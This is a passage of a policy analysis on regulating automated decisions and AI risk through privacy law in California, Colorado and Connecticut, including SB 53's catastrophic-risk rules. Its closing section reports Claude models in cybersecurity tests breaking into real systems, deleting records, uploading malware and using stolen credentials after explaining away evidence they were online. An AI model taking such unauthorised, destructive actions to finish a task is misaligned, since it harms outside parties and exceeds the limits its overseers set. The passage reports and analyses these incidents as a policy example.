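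The California Privacy Rights Act did not define automated decision-making technology. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls its provision on the technology "essentially a placeholder". Few voters are likely to have had AI policy in mind, since the vote came two years before ChatGPT's release. The act's opening findings, reproduced in Californians for Consumer Privacy's *Text of the California Privacy Rights Act*, begin with the right of privacy that voters added to the state constitution in 1972.

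The legislature can amend Proposition 24 only in ways that further its purpose. Legislators who disliked the agency's plans therefore couldn't easily cancel its mandate, and had to persuade the agency to use it sparingly.

### How the rules shrank between 2023 and 2025

CalChamber, the California Chamber of Commerce, points out that the California Privacy Protection Agency began its first formal rulemaking in July 2022, a week after its deadline, and that its first set of rules covered only eight of the fifteen required areas. Automated decisions were among the areas not covered. The agency asked for comments on them in February 2023, according to its *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*.

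The agency's first draft, in November 2023, covered any system that used personal data and computation to make a decision or help a human make one. Read literally, that could include a spreadsheet. By March 2024, to be covered, a system had to "substantially facilitate" a human decision, for example by producing a score that a manager treated as a key factor. The agency kept that wording in its *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), which opened the formal process in November. The final rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

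| | Proposal of November 2024 | Final rules of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Replaces or substantially facilitates human decisions | Replaces or substantially replaces human decisions |
| Decisions | Lending, housing, education, work, health care, insurance, criminal justice, essential goods and services | Lending, housing, education, work, health care |
| Advertising | Opt-out from profiling for behavioural advertising | Not covered by the automated decision rules |
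| Model training | Notice, opt-out and risk assessment for some training | Risk assessment for a narrower set of training uses |

The change to the rules on advertising and training was larger than the table shows. In a fact sheet on the March 2024 draft, the California Privacy Protection Agency listed profiling for advertising and using personal data to train covered systems as the only two uses with no exceptions to the opt-out. For some other uses, a company could have denied an opt-out if, for instance, it offered a human appeal.

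The California Privacy Protection Agency also deleted its definition of artificial intelligence. One commenter feared that companies would call their software AI and claim an exemption. The agency replied that the rules apply to any technology that processes personal data and replaces human decisions. That answer is convincing, since a neural network that rejects job applicants is covered whatever its owner calls it.

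Developers of general-purpose models gained more from a change to the risk assessment rules. The proposal would have required an assessment when a business trained a system that could generate deepfakes or operate generative models. Under the final rules, a business needs an assessment for training only if it intends to use personal data to train software for significant decisions, for identifying people, or for analysing their faces, emotions or bodies. Training an ordinary chatbot would usually not require one.

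The proposal would also have banned a business from processing personal information if the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits. The final text instead makes this ban the "goal" of a risk assessment, using the wording of Proposition 24.

In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), the agency said it made most of the cuts to "simplify implementation for businesses at this time". It said it might revisit the definitions of covered technology and significant decisions.

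### What the official estimates measured

The California Department of Finance (2024) reviewed the California Privacy Protection Agency's first estimate, which put direct costs to about 52,000 businesses at $3.5 billion in the first year and an average of $1.0 billion a year afterwards. The agency later estimated the ten-year total at $9.7 billion for its original proposal and $4.8 billion for the narrowed rules.

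These totals cover a whole package of rules. Annual cybersecurity audits account for 71% of the lower figure, and the automated decision rules account for 9%, or $448 million. The agency expected the automated decision rules to apply to 5,233 firms, a tenth of covered businesses, at a cost of about $86,000 per firm over ten years. It based that proportion on its own "knowledge and expertise", which makes it little more than an informed guess.

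Some of the savings came from a change in how the agency counted costs, rather than from lighter rules. The agency decided that companies should already have been following a recognised security framework under existing law, so it stopped counting that part of the audit work as a new cost.

CalChamber called the economic analysis "paper-thin" and complained that even the agency admitted tens of thousands of people would lose their jobs. The agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* forecasts 92,000 fewer jobs in 2028, but also 358,000 additional jobs in 2037. Its estimate of $282 billion in benefits counts only reduced losses from cybercrime. Both sides' figures are therefore little help in deciding whether people should be able to opt out of automated decisions.

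### The dispute over the agency's authority

In its comments on the proposal, CalChamber (2025) argued that the agency had exceeded its authority and was encroaching on the powers of the legislature and the governor. In its view, voters had authorised rules only on certain issues within automated decision-making.

Alastair Mactaggart, who had led and largely financed the campaign for Proposition 24 before joining the agency's board, made a similar objection. In November 2024 he cast the only vote against starting the formal process, because he thought the draft reached far too many ordinary businesses and had strayed from privacy.

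About two dozen legislators asked for changes in early 2025. In an April letter, Governor Gavin Newsom urged the agency to write the rules Proposition 24 required without going beyond its mandate. The agency published its narrower text on 9 May. Mondaq attributes the narrowing to opposition from industry, legislators and the governor. That is probably right, although board members had begun discussing cuts before Newsom's letter. The governor appoints two of the five board members, including the chair, so the board had reason to take his view seriously.

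Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, replied that the statute gave the agency broad authority over access and opt-out rights, and that voters had not asked for protections weakened by large companies. It still thought the final rules gave Californians more protection than people in most states have.

The wording of Proposition 24 supports each side on different points. It mentions profiling, so an opt-out from profiling at work or in public fits the mandate fairly well. An opt-out from advertising is harder to justify. The measure already let people opt out of advertising based on their activity across different companies' websites, but it allowed a company to advertise to its own customers using its own data. The draft would have let people refuse that too, so Mactaggart could plausibly argue that voters had settled the question.

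An opt-out from training is the hardest to justify, because a company that trains a model on someone's data is not yet using the model to make a decision about anyone. The instruction on risk assessments is a better basis for rules on training because it covers any risky use of personal data. The final rules kept a risk assessment for training but dropped the opt-out.

The agency never conceded that it lacked authority for the broader draft. The state's Office of Administrative Law approved the final text on 22 September 2025 (*Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*, 2025). The office checks, among other things, that an agency has the power to issue its regulations, so the approval supports the agency's authority to issue the narrow rules but leaves open whether the agency could adopt broader ones.

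Before the last round of comments, the agency had removed most of what businesses disliked about the automated decision rules. It made no substantive changes after that round. CalChamber still complained that requests from the governor and legislators had "fallen on deaf ears", which is true only of the last round.

### How the rules apply to a job applicant

Suppose a Fresno freight company with $60 million in annual revenue uses software to score applications for a dispatcher job from 0 to 100. The software rejects everyone who scores below 55, including a woman who scores 48, and sends the rest to a recruiter.

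The privacy law applies because the company's revenue exceeds the threshold of about $28 million. A smaller company would be covered only if it handled data on at least 100,000 people or households a year, or made more than half its revenue from selling or sharing data. The law generally exempts nonprofits and government agencies, so a city using the same software would have no duties under these rules. Unlike the federal bill of 2022, California's law protects job applicants. Inside Privacy lists hiring, pay, promotion, work allocation and dismissal among the decisions the rules cover.

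**Human involvement.** The software's rejection counts as an automated decision only if no human was properly involved. To be properly involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the score, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. The recruiter in Fresno never sees applications below 55, so the software decided this one. If he reviewed every file properly, the automated decision rules would not apply. The employment law firm Littler suggests that employers ask vendors whether their tools allow this kind of review.

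**Risk assessment.** The company must record its purpose, the kinds of data it uses, the software's logic and output, the benefits, the possible harms to applicants, and its safeguards. If it begins using the software in 2026 or later, it must complete this assessment first. The agency dropped a requirement to identify how the company had evaluated the software for accuracy and discrimination, and now says a business may consider such checks. The company must send the agency basic information about its assessments, and an executive must certify under penalty of perjury that the information is true. The company must provide the full report only if the agency or the attorney general asks for it, and then has 30 days to do so.

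**Notice.** By the time it collects the applicant's data for this purpose, the company must tell her why it uses the software, which kinds of data affect the score, and what happens to people who opt out. Littler adds that the notice must explain her rights and how to use them. The company can put all this in the privacy notice it already gives applicants, which she may well not read.

Normally, the company would have to let the applicant opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human who could overturn the result. In hiring, however, it can deny her both options if it uses the software only to assess her ability to do the job and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A test of scheduling skills might qualify, but a score that also predicted how soon she would quit probably would not, since that is not a matter of ability.

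The proposal would have made the company evaluate its software before relying on the hiring exception. Now the software only has to work and not discriminate. In principle that is a stricter standard, because careful testing is no defence if the software fails or discriminates. But a company can claim the exception without having tested anything, and a rejected applicant has little chance of showing that the claim was wrong.

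California's rules let a person scored by a company's software ask how it processed her data, what it produced and how the company used the score. The company may withhold trade secrets without review by a court or regulator, which EU law requires. California's privacy agency also dropped a requirement that companies notify people of adverse decisions, so she has to remember the original notice and make a request.

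An applicant can't sue a company for breaking these rules. Only California's privacy agency and the attorney general can enforce them, with penalties of about $2,700 per violation, or about $8,000 if the violation is intentional. The penalty is small for one applicant, but it adds up if a company has failed to notify thousands.

California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) announced the approval and the phased start:

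- 1 January 2026: the regulations take effect, and new high-risk uses of data need an assessment first;
- 1 January 2027: the duties on notice, opt-out and access begin for automated decisions;
- 31 December 2027: companies must have assessed high-risk uses that began before 2026;
- 1 April 2028: companies make their first submissions about their assessments.

### SB 53 and catastrophic risk

A week after the privacy rules were approved, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. A year earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill also written by Senator Scott Wiener. SB 53 went through the legislature as an ordinary AI bill, so Wiener did not have to base it on a privacy mandate.

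The Act covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. It applies whether or not the training data identifies anyone. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing at least one of these things:

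- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess these risks, what level of capability would trigger safeguards, and how they protect their models from theft. The framework must also cover risks from using models inside the company. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The Act does not set a minimum safety standard or require state approval for a release, so a developer with weak thresholds could comply by publishing and following them.

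Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The privacy regulations have no comparable rule that directly addresses misalignment.

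Large developers also send the same office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The Act gives the privacy agency no role, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Act also protects certain employees who report dangers.

The two regimes rarely overlap. The freight company's hiring software falls far below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a frontier developer could comply fully with SB 53 while using a biased recruitment tool. The threshold also has a weakness, since a developer that achieved dangerous capabilities with less computing would fall outside the Act. To keep the Act's definitions current, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, beginning by January 2027.

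Newsom's support for SB 53 also helps explain his objection to the agency's draft. He was willing to approve AI rules, including rules on extreme risks, but he wanted AI policy to come from bills he could sign or veto.

### Both regimes in December 2026

The duties on automated decisions were less than four weeks from taking effect, more than six years after the vote on Proposition 24. Until they took effect, the agency could fine companies only under other parts of the privacy law. In November it used those parts to fine Hertz $1.55 million (*Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine*, 2026).

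The agency's new projects were mostly about ordinary privacy. On 4 December it published *CalPrivacy Releases Notice of Proposed Regulatory Action for Opt-out Preference Signals (OOPS)* (2026), inviting comments on the signals that browsers can send to tell websites about a user's privacy choices. A month earlier, in *Notices & Disclosures*, Zhao and Shaikh (2026) had given the board recommendations for changing privacy policies. None of the five concerned the notice for automated decisions.

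SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The Office of Emergency Services is due to start publishing annual summaries of reported incidents in 2027, without naming the developers. These should give outsiders their first overall view of the reports. Both regimes also faced the possibility that Congress would override state rules.

The legislature was also adding AI laws. On 30 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which amends labour law instead of privacy law. It bans employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Tobey, Carr and Atleson explain in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026) that if an employer relies primarily on such a system, a human must corroborate the output and the employer must notify the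 worker.

SB 947 gives fired workers a notice similar to the notice of adverse decisions that the privacy agency had deleted. It also covers systems that a manager relies on heavily, which the agency had removed from its definition. CalChamber opposed this bill too, objecting to its broad definitions, but it could no longer argue that the wrong body was making the policy. The bill's ban covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring, so it does not help the Fresno applicant.

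Two other new laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, set up a state-recognised system for independent AI audits. WilmerHale expects outside assessments to become a larger part of AI compliance. The privacy regulations, by contrast, let a company assess its own hiring software and keep the report to itself unless someone asks for it.

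## Profiling rules and AI acts in Colorado and Connecticut

Colorado and Connecticut each tried to regulate automated decisions through both a privacy statute and separate AI legislation. Colorado passed a strict AI act in 2024 but replaced it with a milder one before it took effect. Connecticut passed an AI act in 2026, after two earlier bills failed. Connecticut's privacy law still includes one of the duties that Colorado dropped, an impact assessment for software that helps decide who gets a home or a loan.

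### Profiling in Colorado's privacy act

Colorado's legislature passed the state's privacy act, SB 21-190, in 2021, and it became enforceable in July 2023. The act lets people opt out of profiling used in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. For example, someone looking for an apartment could tell a large landlord not to score her with software. She could not sue if the landlord ignored her, because the act gives individuals no right of action (Privacy World, 2021).

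The act also requires a data protection assessment when a company's use of personal data presents a heightened risk of harm. The official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Protect Personal Data Privacy*, lists profiling, targeted advertising, and the sale of data as examples. State regulations require a company responding to an access request to include its profiling decisions and the inferences it has drawn about the person.

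The act does not apply to employee data, so it did little about hiring software.

### The AI act of 2024

SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in 2024, applied to "high-risk" AI systems used in important decisions about people's access to jobs, housing, education, health care and other necessities, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). It mainly targeted algorithmic discrimination, in which an AI system causes people to be unlawfully treated worse because of traits such as race, sex or disability.

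Developers and deployers (the companies that use a system) would both have had to take reasonable care to avoid such discrimination. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists the other main duties. Developers would have had to share information about a system's purpose, training and known risks. Deployers would have had to run a risk-management programme, carry out impact assessments, and give people notices and explanations. Companies would also have had to notify the attorney general of known or reasonably foreseeable discrimination.

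The duty of care in SB 24-205 was the largest step beyond the privacy act. The privacy act lets a company record a risk of bias in a data protection assessment and continue if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risk. Under SB 24-205, the attorney general could have argued that continuing was itself a failure of reasonable care.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act, under the state's consumer protection law. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that many people still feared private lawsuits based on the act's alleged ambiguities.

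### How Colorado repealed the act before it took effect

Polis signed SB 24-205 with reservations and asked legislators to revise it in 2025, before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They did not agree on changes in the regular session. In a special session later that year, several competing bills failed, and the legislature only postponed the act's start date to 30 June 2026.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 singled out Colorado's AI act, and in April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block it, mainly on free speech grounds. The Justice Department asked to join the case with an equal protection claim. According to Alston & Bird, Attorney General Phil Weiser agreed not to enforce the act until he had finished writing rules or the legislature had amended it.

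The legislature passed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 12 May 2026, and Polis signed it two days later. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says a bipartisan legislative committee had recommended the changes, and links them to worries about overregulation and to the federal campaign against state AI laws. The campaign probably affected the timing more than the decision to replace the act, because Polis had wanted a weaker act since signing the first one.

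Davis Polk says the new act leaves out the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and some detailed disclosures. It also omits a diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026).

### What the 2026 act requires

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* is closer to privacy law than the act it replaced. It regulates automated decision-making technology rather than "high-risk" AI, and defines that technology as technology that "processes personal data" and produces output used to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. It takes its definition of personal data and its basic definition of a consumer from the privacy act, but adds employees and job applicants to the latter.

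The new trigger will rarely matter, because a company can hardly make a decision about someone without using data about them. Parties could dispute whether the trigger covers a tool that uses only public information, which the privacy act does not count as personal data.

Suppose a Denver warehouse uses software to rank job applicants, and a manager interviews only the top twenty. The act applies if the software "materially influences" the decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A ranking that determines who gets an interview would almost certainly qualify, even though a human chooses whom to hire.

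The warehouse has to tell applicants in advance that it uses the software, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, and tell her how to request more information. She can then correct factual errors, such as a missing year of experience, but she can't demand that the score itself be corrected.

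She can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, look at the relevant evidence, and not simply default to the software's output. This definition of human review is stricter than in most privacy statutes, but the warehouse has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer that rejects 5,000 applicants a month will probably argue that reviewing them all is not commercially reasonable.

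The firm that built the software must tell the warehouse about the software's intended uses, known limitations and training data, and notify it of important updates. Existing discrimination law still applies to both companies. A court has to decide each company's share of the fault, and a contract generally can't make one company cover liability for the other's own discrimination. That gives a developer some reason to test for bias, although the act no longer requires it.

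The Colorado act has large exceptions. Hospitals and other bodies covered by federal health privacy law are mostly exempt except in employment matters, and insurers covered by Colorado's separate law on insurance algorithms count as compliant. A lender can use the notice that federal credit law already requires if it also contains the information that a notice must include under the Colorado act.

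The attorney general remains the only enforcer, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to correct a fixable violation. He can skip this step if the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the act would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### The fight over Colorado's regulations

The act leaves some of its most important terms to the attorney general's rules. The first draft of those rules, published on 11 August 2026, proposed detailed standards for material influence and human review, and extended obligations to "midstream" developers, according to Byte Back (2026).

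Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The comments were written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and addressed a revised draft of 6 October. Weiser's department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objected that this statement does not bind the department and that nobody had estimated what the rules would cost. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules at the hearing on 26 October. The Chamber's complaint about timing is reasonable, since companies would get the final rules only shortly before they had to comply. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January 2027 as the start date.

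### Connecticut's SB 2

Connecticut's Senate passed one AI bill in 2024 and another in 2025, both numbered SB 2. Both died in the House after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. In 2025 he worried that the bill would damage the state's technology sector, according to CT Mirror (2025).

The original version of the 2025 bill closely resembled Colorado's first AI act. According to an official analysis (Connecticut General Assembly, 2025), it would have required impact assessments and a yearly review of each deployed system for algorithmic discrimination. Developers of general-purpose AI models that could be used in high-risk systems would have had to supply documentation, partly so that companies using those models could complete their assessments.

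The Senate removed most of this before voting. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (2025) lists the deletions, including the provisions on reasonable care, developers and general-purpose AI. The remaining rules on decisions were fairly mild. A company would have had to tell people that a high-risk system was involved, give the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, and let them correct their data. People could have appealed only if the decision was based on incorrect data.

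The Senate passed this weakened version on 14 May 2025, but the governor still did not support it, and the House never voted on it.

### What the privacy bill achieved instead

Six weeks later, on 25 June, Lamont signed SB 1295, which amended Connecticut's privacy act. Byte Back (2025) attributes the bill to Senator James Maroney, who had also led the campaign for SB 2. Most of SB 1295's privacy provisions took effect on 1 July 2026.

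Connecticut's earlier privacy act let people opt out of profiling only for "solely" automated decisions. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Broadband Internet, Gaming, Social Media, Online Services* (2025), as enacted, extends the opt-out to "any automated decision" with a legal or similarly significant effect. A landlord can therefore no longer avoid the opt-out just by having an employee approve each result, though the act does not define how much human judgment is needed before a decision no longer counts as automated.

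The law also lets people contest the result. Suppose a Hartford landlord's software rejects a tenant because it recorded her monthly income as $2,400 instead of $4,200. She can question the result, learn the reason for it and see the data. Because the decision concerns housing, she can also correct the figure and have the landlord evaluate her again. This provision gives no right to a new evaluation for other kinds of decisions.

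All these rights to contest apply only "if feasible". Kim's *The Connecticut Data Privacy Act Gets an Overhaul (Again)* contrasts this with Minnesota's privacy law, which has no such limit and so forces companies to design profiling they can explain. In Connecticut, a company that chooses an opaque model may be able to say that an explanation is not feasible.

Since 1 August 2026, companies have also had to do an impact assessment for new profiling of this kind. They must describe the profiling's purpose, the data it uses, any foreseeable risk of harm and what they have done about it, and how they measure performance and monitor the system after launch. The attorney general can demand the assessment in an investigation, but it stays confidential. Kim points out that the assessment needs to cover only what the company reasonably knows or has available, so companies may not have to run new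 tests.

Companies still face some pressure to test for bias. Evidence of whether a company tested is now relevant in state-law suits over discriminatory use of data. The privacy act also lets companies use personal data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias in their profiling.

The bill's only rule on model training requires a company's privacy notice to state whether the company collects, uses or sells personal data to train large language models. The rule does not give people a right to refuse or require the company to assess what the model can do. The law firm BCLP wrote that Connecticut had enacted this "quietly", with little of the attention that AI bills in other states received.

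### SB 5 and the return of the AI bill

Connecticut passed an AI act, SB 5, in 2026. CT Mirror reports that the Senate approved it by 32 votes to 4 and the House by 131 to 17. Governor Lamont announced on 2 June that he had signed it. The act covers much besides AI in business, including social media and young people, and worker training.

Connecticut's SB 5 mainly requires disclosure in its rules on employment software. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes the act as requiring "a heads-up, not an audit or assessment". Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) note that the employment rules require no risk assessments and do not address "algorithmic discrimination", the central concept of Colorado's first act. The rules apply to systems that employers deploy from 1 October 2027.

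SB 5 also protects whistleblowers at companies that develop frontier models, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026). California's SB 53 has similar protections, but Connecticut's privacy act and the version of SB 2 that the state Senate passed in 2025 had none.

### Was privacy law the easier route?

| Law or bill | Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Risk or impact assessment | Covers hiring by employers | Outcome |
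|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado privacy act, 2021 | No | Yes | No | In force |
| Colorado AI act, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Repealed before it took effect |
| Connecticut SB 2, original 2025 text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weakened by the Senate |
| Connecticut SB 2, Senate version | No | No | Yes | Died in the House |
| Connecticut SB 1295 (privacy), 2025 | No | Yes | Mostly no | In force |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | No | No | Yes | Starts January 2027 |
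| Connecticut SB 5, employment rules | No | No | Yes | Applies from October 2027 |

Impact assessments are the best evidence that requirements were easier to pass in privacy law than in an AI act. In 2025 Connecticut's Senate deleted them from SB 2, but the legislature added them to the state's privacy act, and the governor signed the change. Kim found these assessments largely consistent with those in Colorado's 2024 AI act. Colorado then repealed its requirement before any company had to complete an assessment, so only Connecticut's took effect.

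But the assessments that passed cover far fewer companies. SB 1295 lists decisions about lending, housing, insurance, jobs, education and health care, yet it exempts many of the organisations that make them. The privacy act does not apply to most banks and insurers, or to hospitals, universities, nonprofits and government bodies. It also exempts data about job applicants that an employer uses for hiring. Housing is one of the few listed areas that the law still largely covers. Banks therefore had much less reason to oppose this assessment duty than the one in SB 2.

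The privacy acts in Colorado and Connecticut omit the duties with the most serious consequences. Neither act requires developers to document their models for customers or holds companies responsible for failing to take reasonable care against biased results. These duties would have fitted awkwardly into the acts, which impose few obligations on a firm that only sells software.

The way SB 1295 passed may also have helped. An earlier version, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Bill No. 1295* (2025), had 13 pages and seems to have dealt mainly with children online. The enacted text has 80 pages and also covers cheap broadband, lottery licences and sports betting. The Senate probably added the profiling rules by amendment, after the public hearing in February. Opponents of AI regulation had less time to organise against the rules, and anyone who wanted the rest of the bill had to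 accept them. This looks somewhat like riding, in Gilbert's sense, but there is no sign that a majority disliked the profiling rules.

SB 2 also contained popular items, such as an online AI academy and a ban on sharing fake intimate images, but the governor's opposition stopped it. The legislature passed the image ban separately that year.

Colorado and Connecticut therefore found it easier to require assessments and grant individual rights through privacy law, partly because its exemptions applied to them too. Neither state tried to use privacy law to impose the duties that provoked the most resistance. Two states are too few to show how such a duty would have fared, though California's privacy agency had to cut back its draft rules under pressure from largely the same opponents.

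### Separate AI acts about decisions

Colorado's 2024 act dealt almost entirely with decisions that affect individuals, even though it was not confined by a privacy statute and legislators could have addressed any AI risk. It would not have required developers to test whether their models could help with a cyberattack. Connecticut's original SB 2 mentioned general-purpose models, but mainly so that other companies could assess decisions made with them.

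In 2026, Colorado extended its rules from automated decisions to chatbots with another bill, HB 26-1263. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, operators will have to estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. These duties also start on 1 January 2027. Like the chatbot duties in Canada's Bill C-34, they mostly concern interactions between a chatbot and its user.

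## Which AI risks privacy-based rules reach and which they miss

Colorado's first AI act shows that legislators can overlook an AI risk even when privacy law has not influenced them. Several scholars still think data protection law makes such oversights more likely, because it directs attention to harms that involve personal data.

### Why a privacy framing might narrow attention

Because data protection law applies only to personal data, legislators who start from it will ask what an AI system does with data about people and may never ask what else the system can do. The law protects the individuals the data describe, so it offers little when a harm is spread thinly across a whole population. It regulates particular events, such as the refusal of a loan or the leak of a patient's file, and therefore misses a model that has learned to find flaws in hospital software but has not caused such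 an event. A committee that receives a privacy bill is also likely to invite privacy experts and spend its time on privacy questions.

In *Beyond the Individual*, Smuha (2021) distinguishes AI harms to individuals, to groups, and to interests shared by the whole of society. She argues that lawmakers often overlook this last kind, societal harm, and that remedies for individual and group harm do not always work against it. Suppose a city installs facial recognition cameras and residents start to avoid protests. Public life in the city would suffer, even though few residents could prove a loss and some may have consented to the cameras.

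In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha models her proposals on environmental law, which protects rivers even when no one has fallen ill. She calls for impact assessments open to public comment, independent monitoring of AI's effects on society, and rights to information and access to courts that do not depend on individual harm.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on generative AI, finds that Article 22 of the GDPR gives limited protection against broader social risks because it applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If a chatbot gives ten million students the same plausible but shallow account of a war, it has made no decision about any of them. The paper warns that many such answers, none exactly wrong, could together erode people's skills, make their views more alike and weaken democracy.

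A regulator's work also follows its statute. Ireland's Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers five years of supervising AI and groups the regulator's observations under transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation (using no more data than necessary), children, and automated decisions. These headings suit a body that enforces the GDPR, but none of them obviously covers a model's ability to write code for cyberattacks.

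There is less evidence that privacy bills limit what legislators ask about in hearings. When Canadian MPs studied Bill C-27, harms from AI came up in more meetings than any privacy topic did. However, the MPs never reached AIDA, the part of the bill on AI, when they voted on amendments, so privacy bills seem to have more effect on what a committee has time to vote on.

### Why privacy law might still be a good base

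Data protection law has the advantage of already being in force. Italy's regulator acted against ChatGPT four months after its release. The EU's AI Office could not enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, more than three and a half years after the release.

A bank can train a model on anonymous records without triggering data protection law, but *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that the law applies again once someone uses the model on an individual. It concludes that data protection law offers ways to fight illegal discrimination, though they are largely untested. The obstacles it lists are that regulators have limited resources, many of the rules are abstract, and the strict rules on sensitive data can leave a company without the information it needs to check for bias.

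However, regulators can apply abstract rules to problems nobody foresaw. The GDPR requires organisations to process data fairly, but doesn't define fairness in detail. *Fairness and Data Protection Impact Assessments* (2021) cites the legal scholar Butterworth, who thinks the UK's privacy regulator has stretched this requirement to deal with collective harms from AI. Butterworth thinks legislation may be needed to set limits on AI and give individuals and groups a way to seek redress. Stretching a vague duty can help people sooner than a new act could, but it makes the law harder for companies to predict.

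Impact assessments are probably the best tool in data protection law for looking beyond a single decision. Under the GDPR, they cover risks to people's rights and freedoms generally, so a good assessment of hiring software should consider whether it keeps one ethnic group out of a profession. *Fairness and Data Protection Impact Assessments* values the duty to carry them out because it makes organisations think about consequences in advance. *Beyond Accuracy* accepts that these assessments may partly make up for Article 22's focus on individual decisions.

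The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The case for privacy law rests mainly on discrimination and unfair decisions, where the harm and the use of personal data usually occur together. Cofone, who told Canadian MPs that AI affects privacy law more closely than any other statute, also wanted AIDA to cover harms to groups and to democracy. None of these arguments supports using data protection law to control a model that can attack a power grid.

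### Three systems under data protection law

The table applies the GDPR's main triggers to three AI systems, assuming that each falls within its territorial reach.

| | Credit-scoring model | Chatbot trained on scraped personal data | Frontier model that enters outside computer systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Yes, about every applicant | Yes, in the training data and many conversations | Only if the systems it enters hold some |
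| Regulated event | Use of data to score or refuse someone | Collection, training, and output about people | Breach of personal data |
| Who has most of the duties | Lender, and sometimes a credit agency | Developer | Organisation that suffers the break-in |
| Duties before harm | Legal basis, notice, impact assessment | Legal basis, notice, data minimisation, often an impact assessment | Keep personal data secure |
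| Duties after harm | Explain, correct, reconsider | Correct or erase data, deal with objections | Notify the regulator, and in serious cases the people affected |
| Largely outside the law | Disadvantages that show only across a group | Help with crimes, effects on public debate | The model's abilities and aims, and the developer's precautions |

The credit-scoring model fits the law well, and an applicant's remaining difficulties are mostly practical, such as finding out that software was involved.

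Privacy-based rules cover only some of a chatbot's risks. If a contractor builds the training dataset to a developer's precise instructions, the developer keeps most of the duties, according to *AI system development*, guidance from the French data protection authority, CNIL. The contractor must follow the instructions and keep the data secure. The law also covers personal data that users type into a chatbot. On 1 December 2026 the Danish authority announced closer scrutiny of companies and public bodies that unintentionally process personal data through public AI tools, after many reports of breaches (Datatilsynet's *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026)). A nurse who pastes a patient's notes into such a tool creates a data protection problem, but a criminal who asks it for help with malware may not.

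The third system now has real counterparts. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In the tests, which an outside partner built, a model had to break into a fictional target to find a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

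In one incident, a model mistook a real company for its fictional target because their names were similar. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic found that the models were misaligned in two ways. They tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they would take harmful actions to finish a task. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to conceal evidence. This is a company's account of its own products, but Anthropic published the transcript it found most troubling and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

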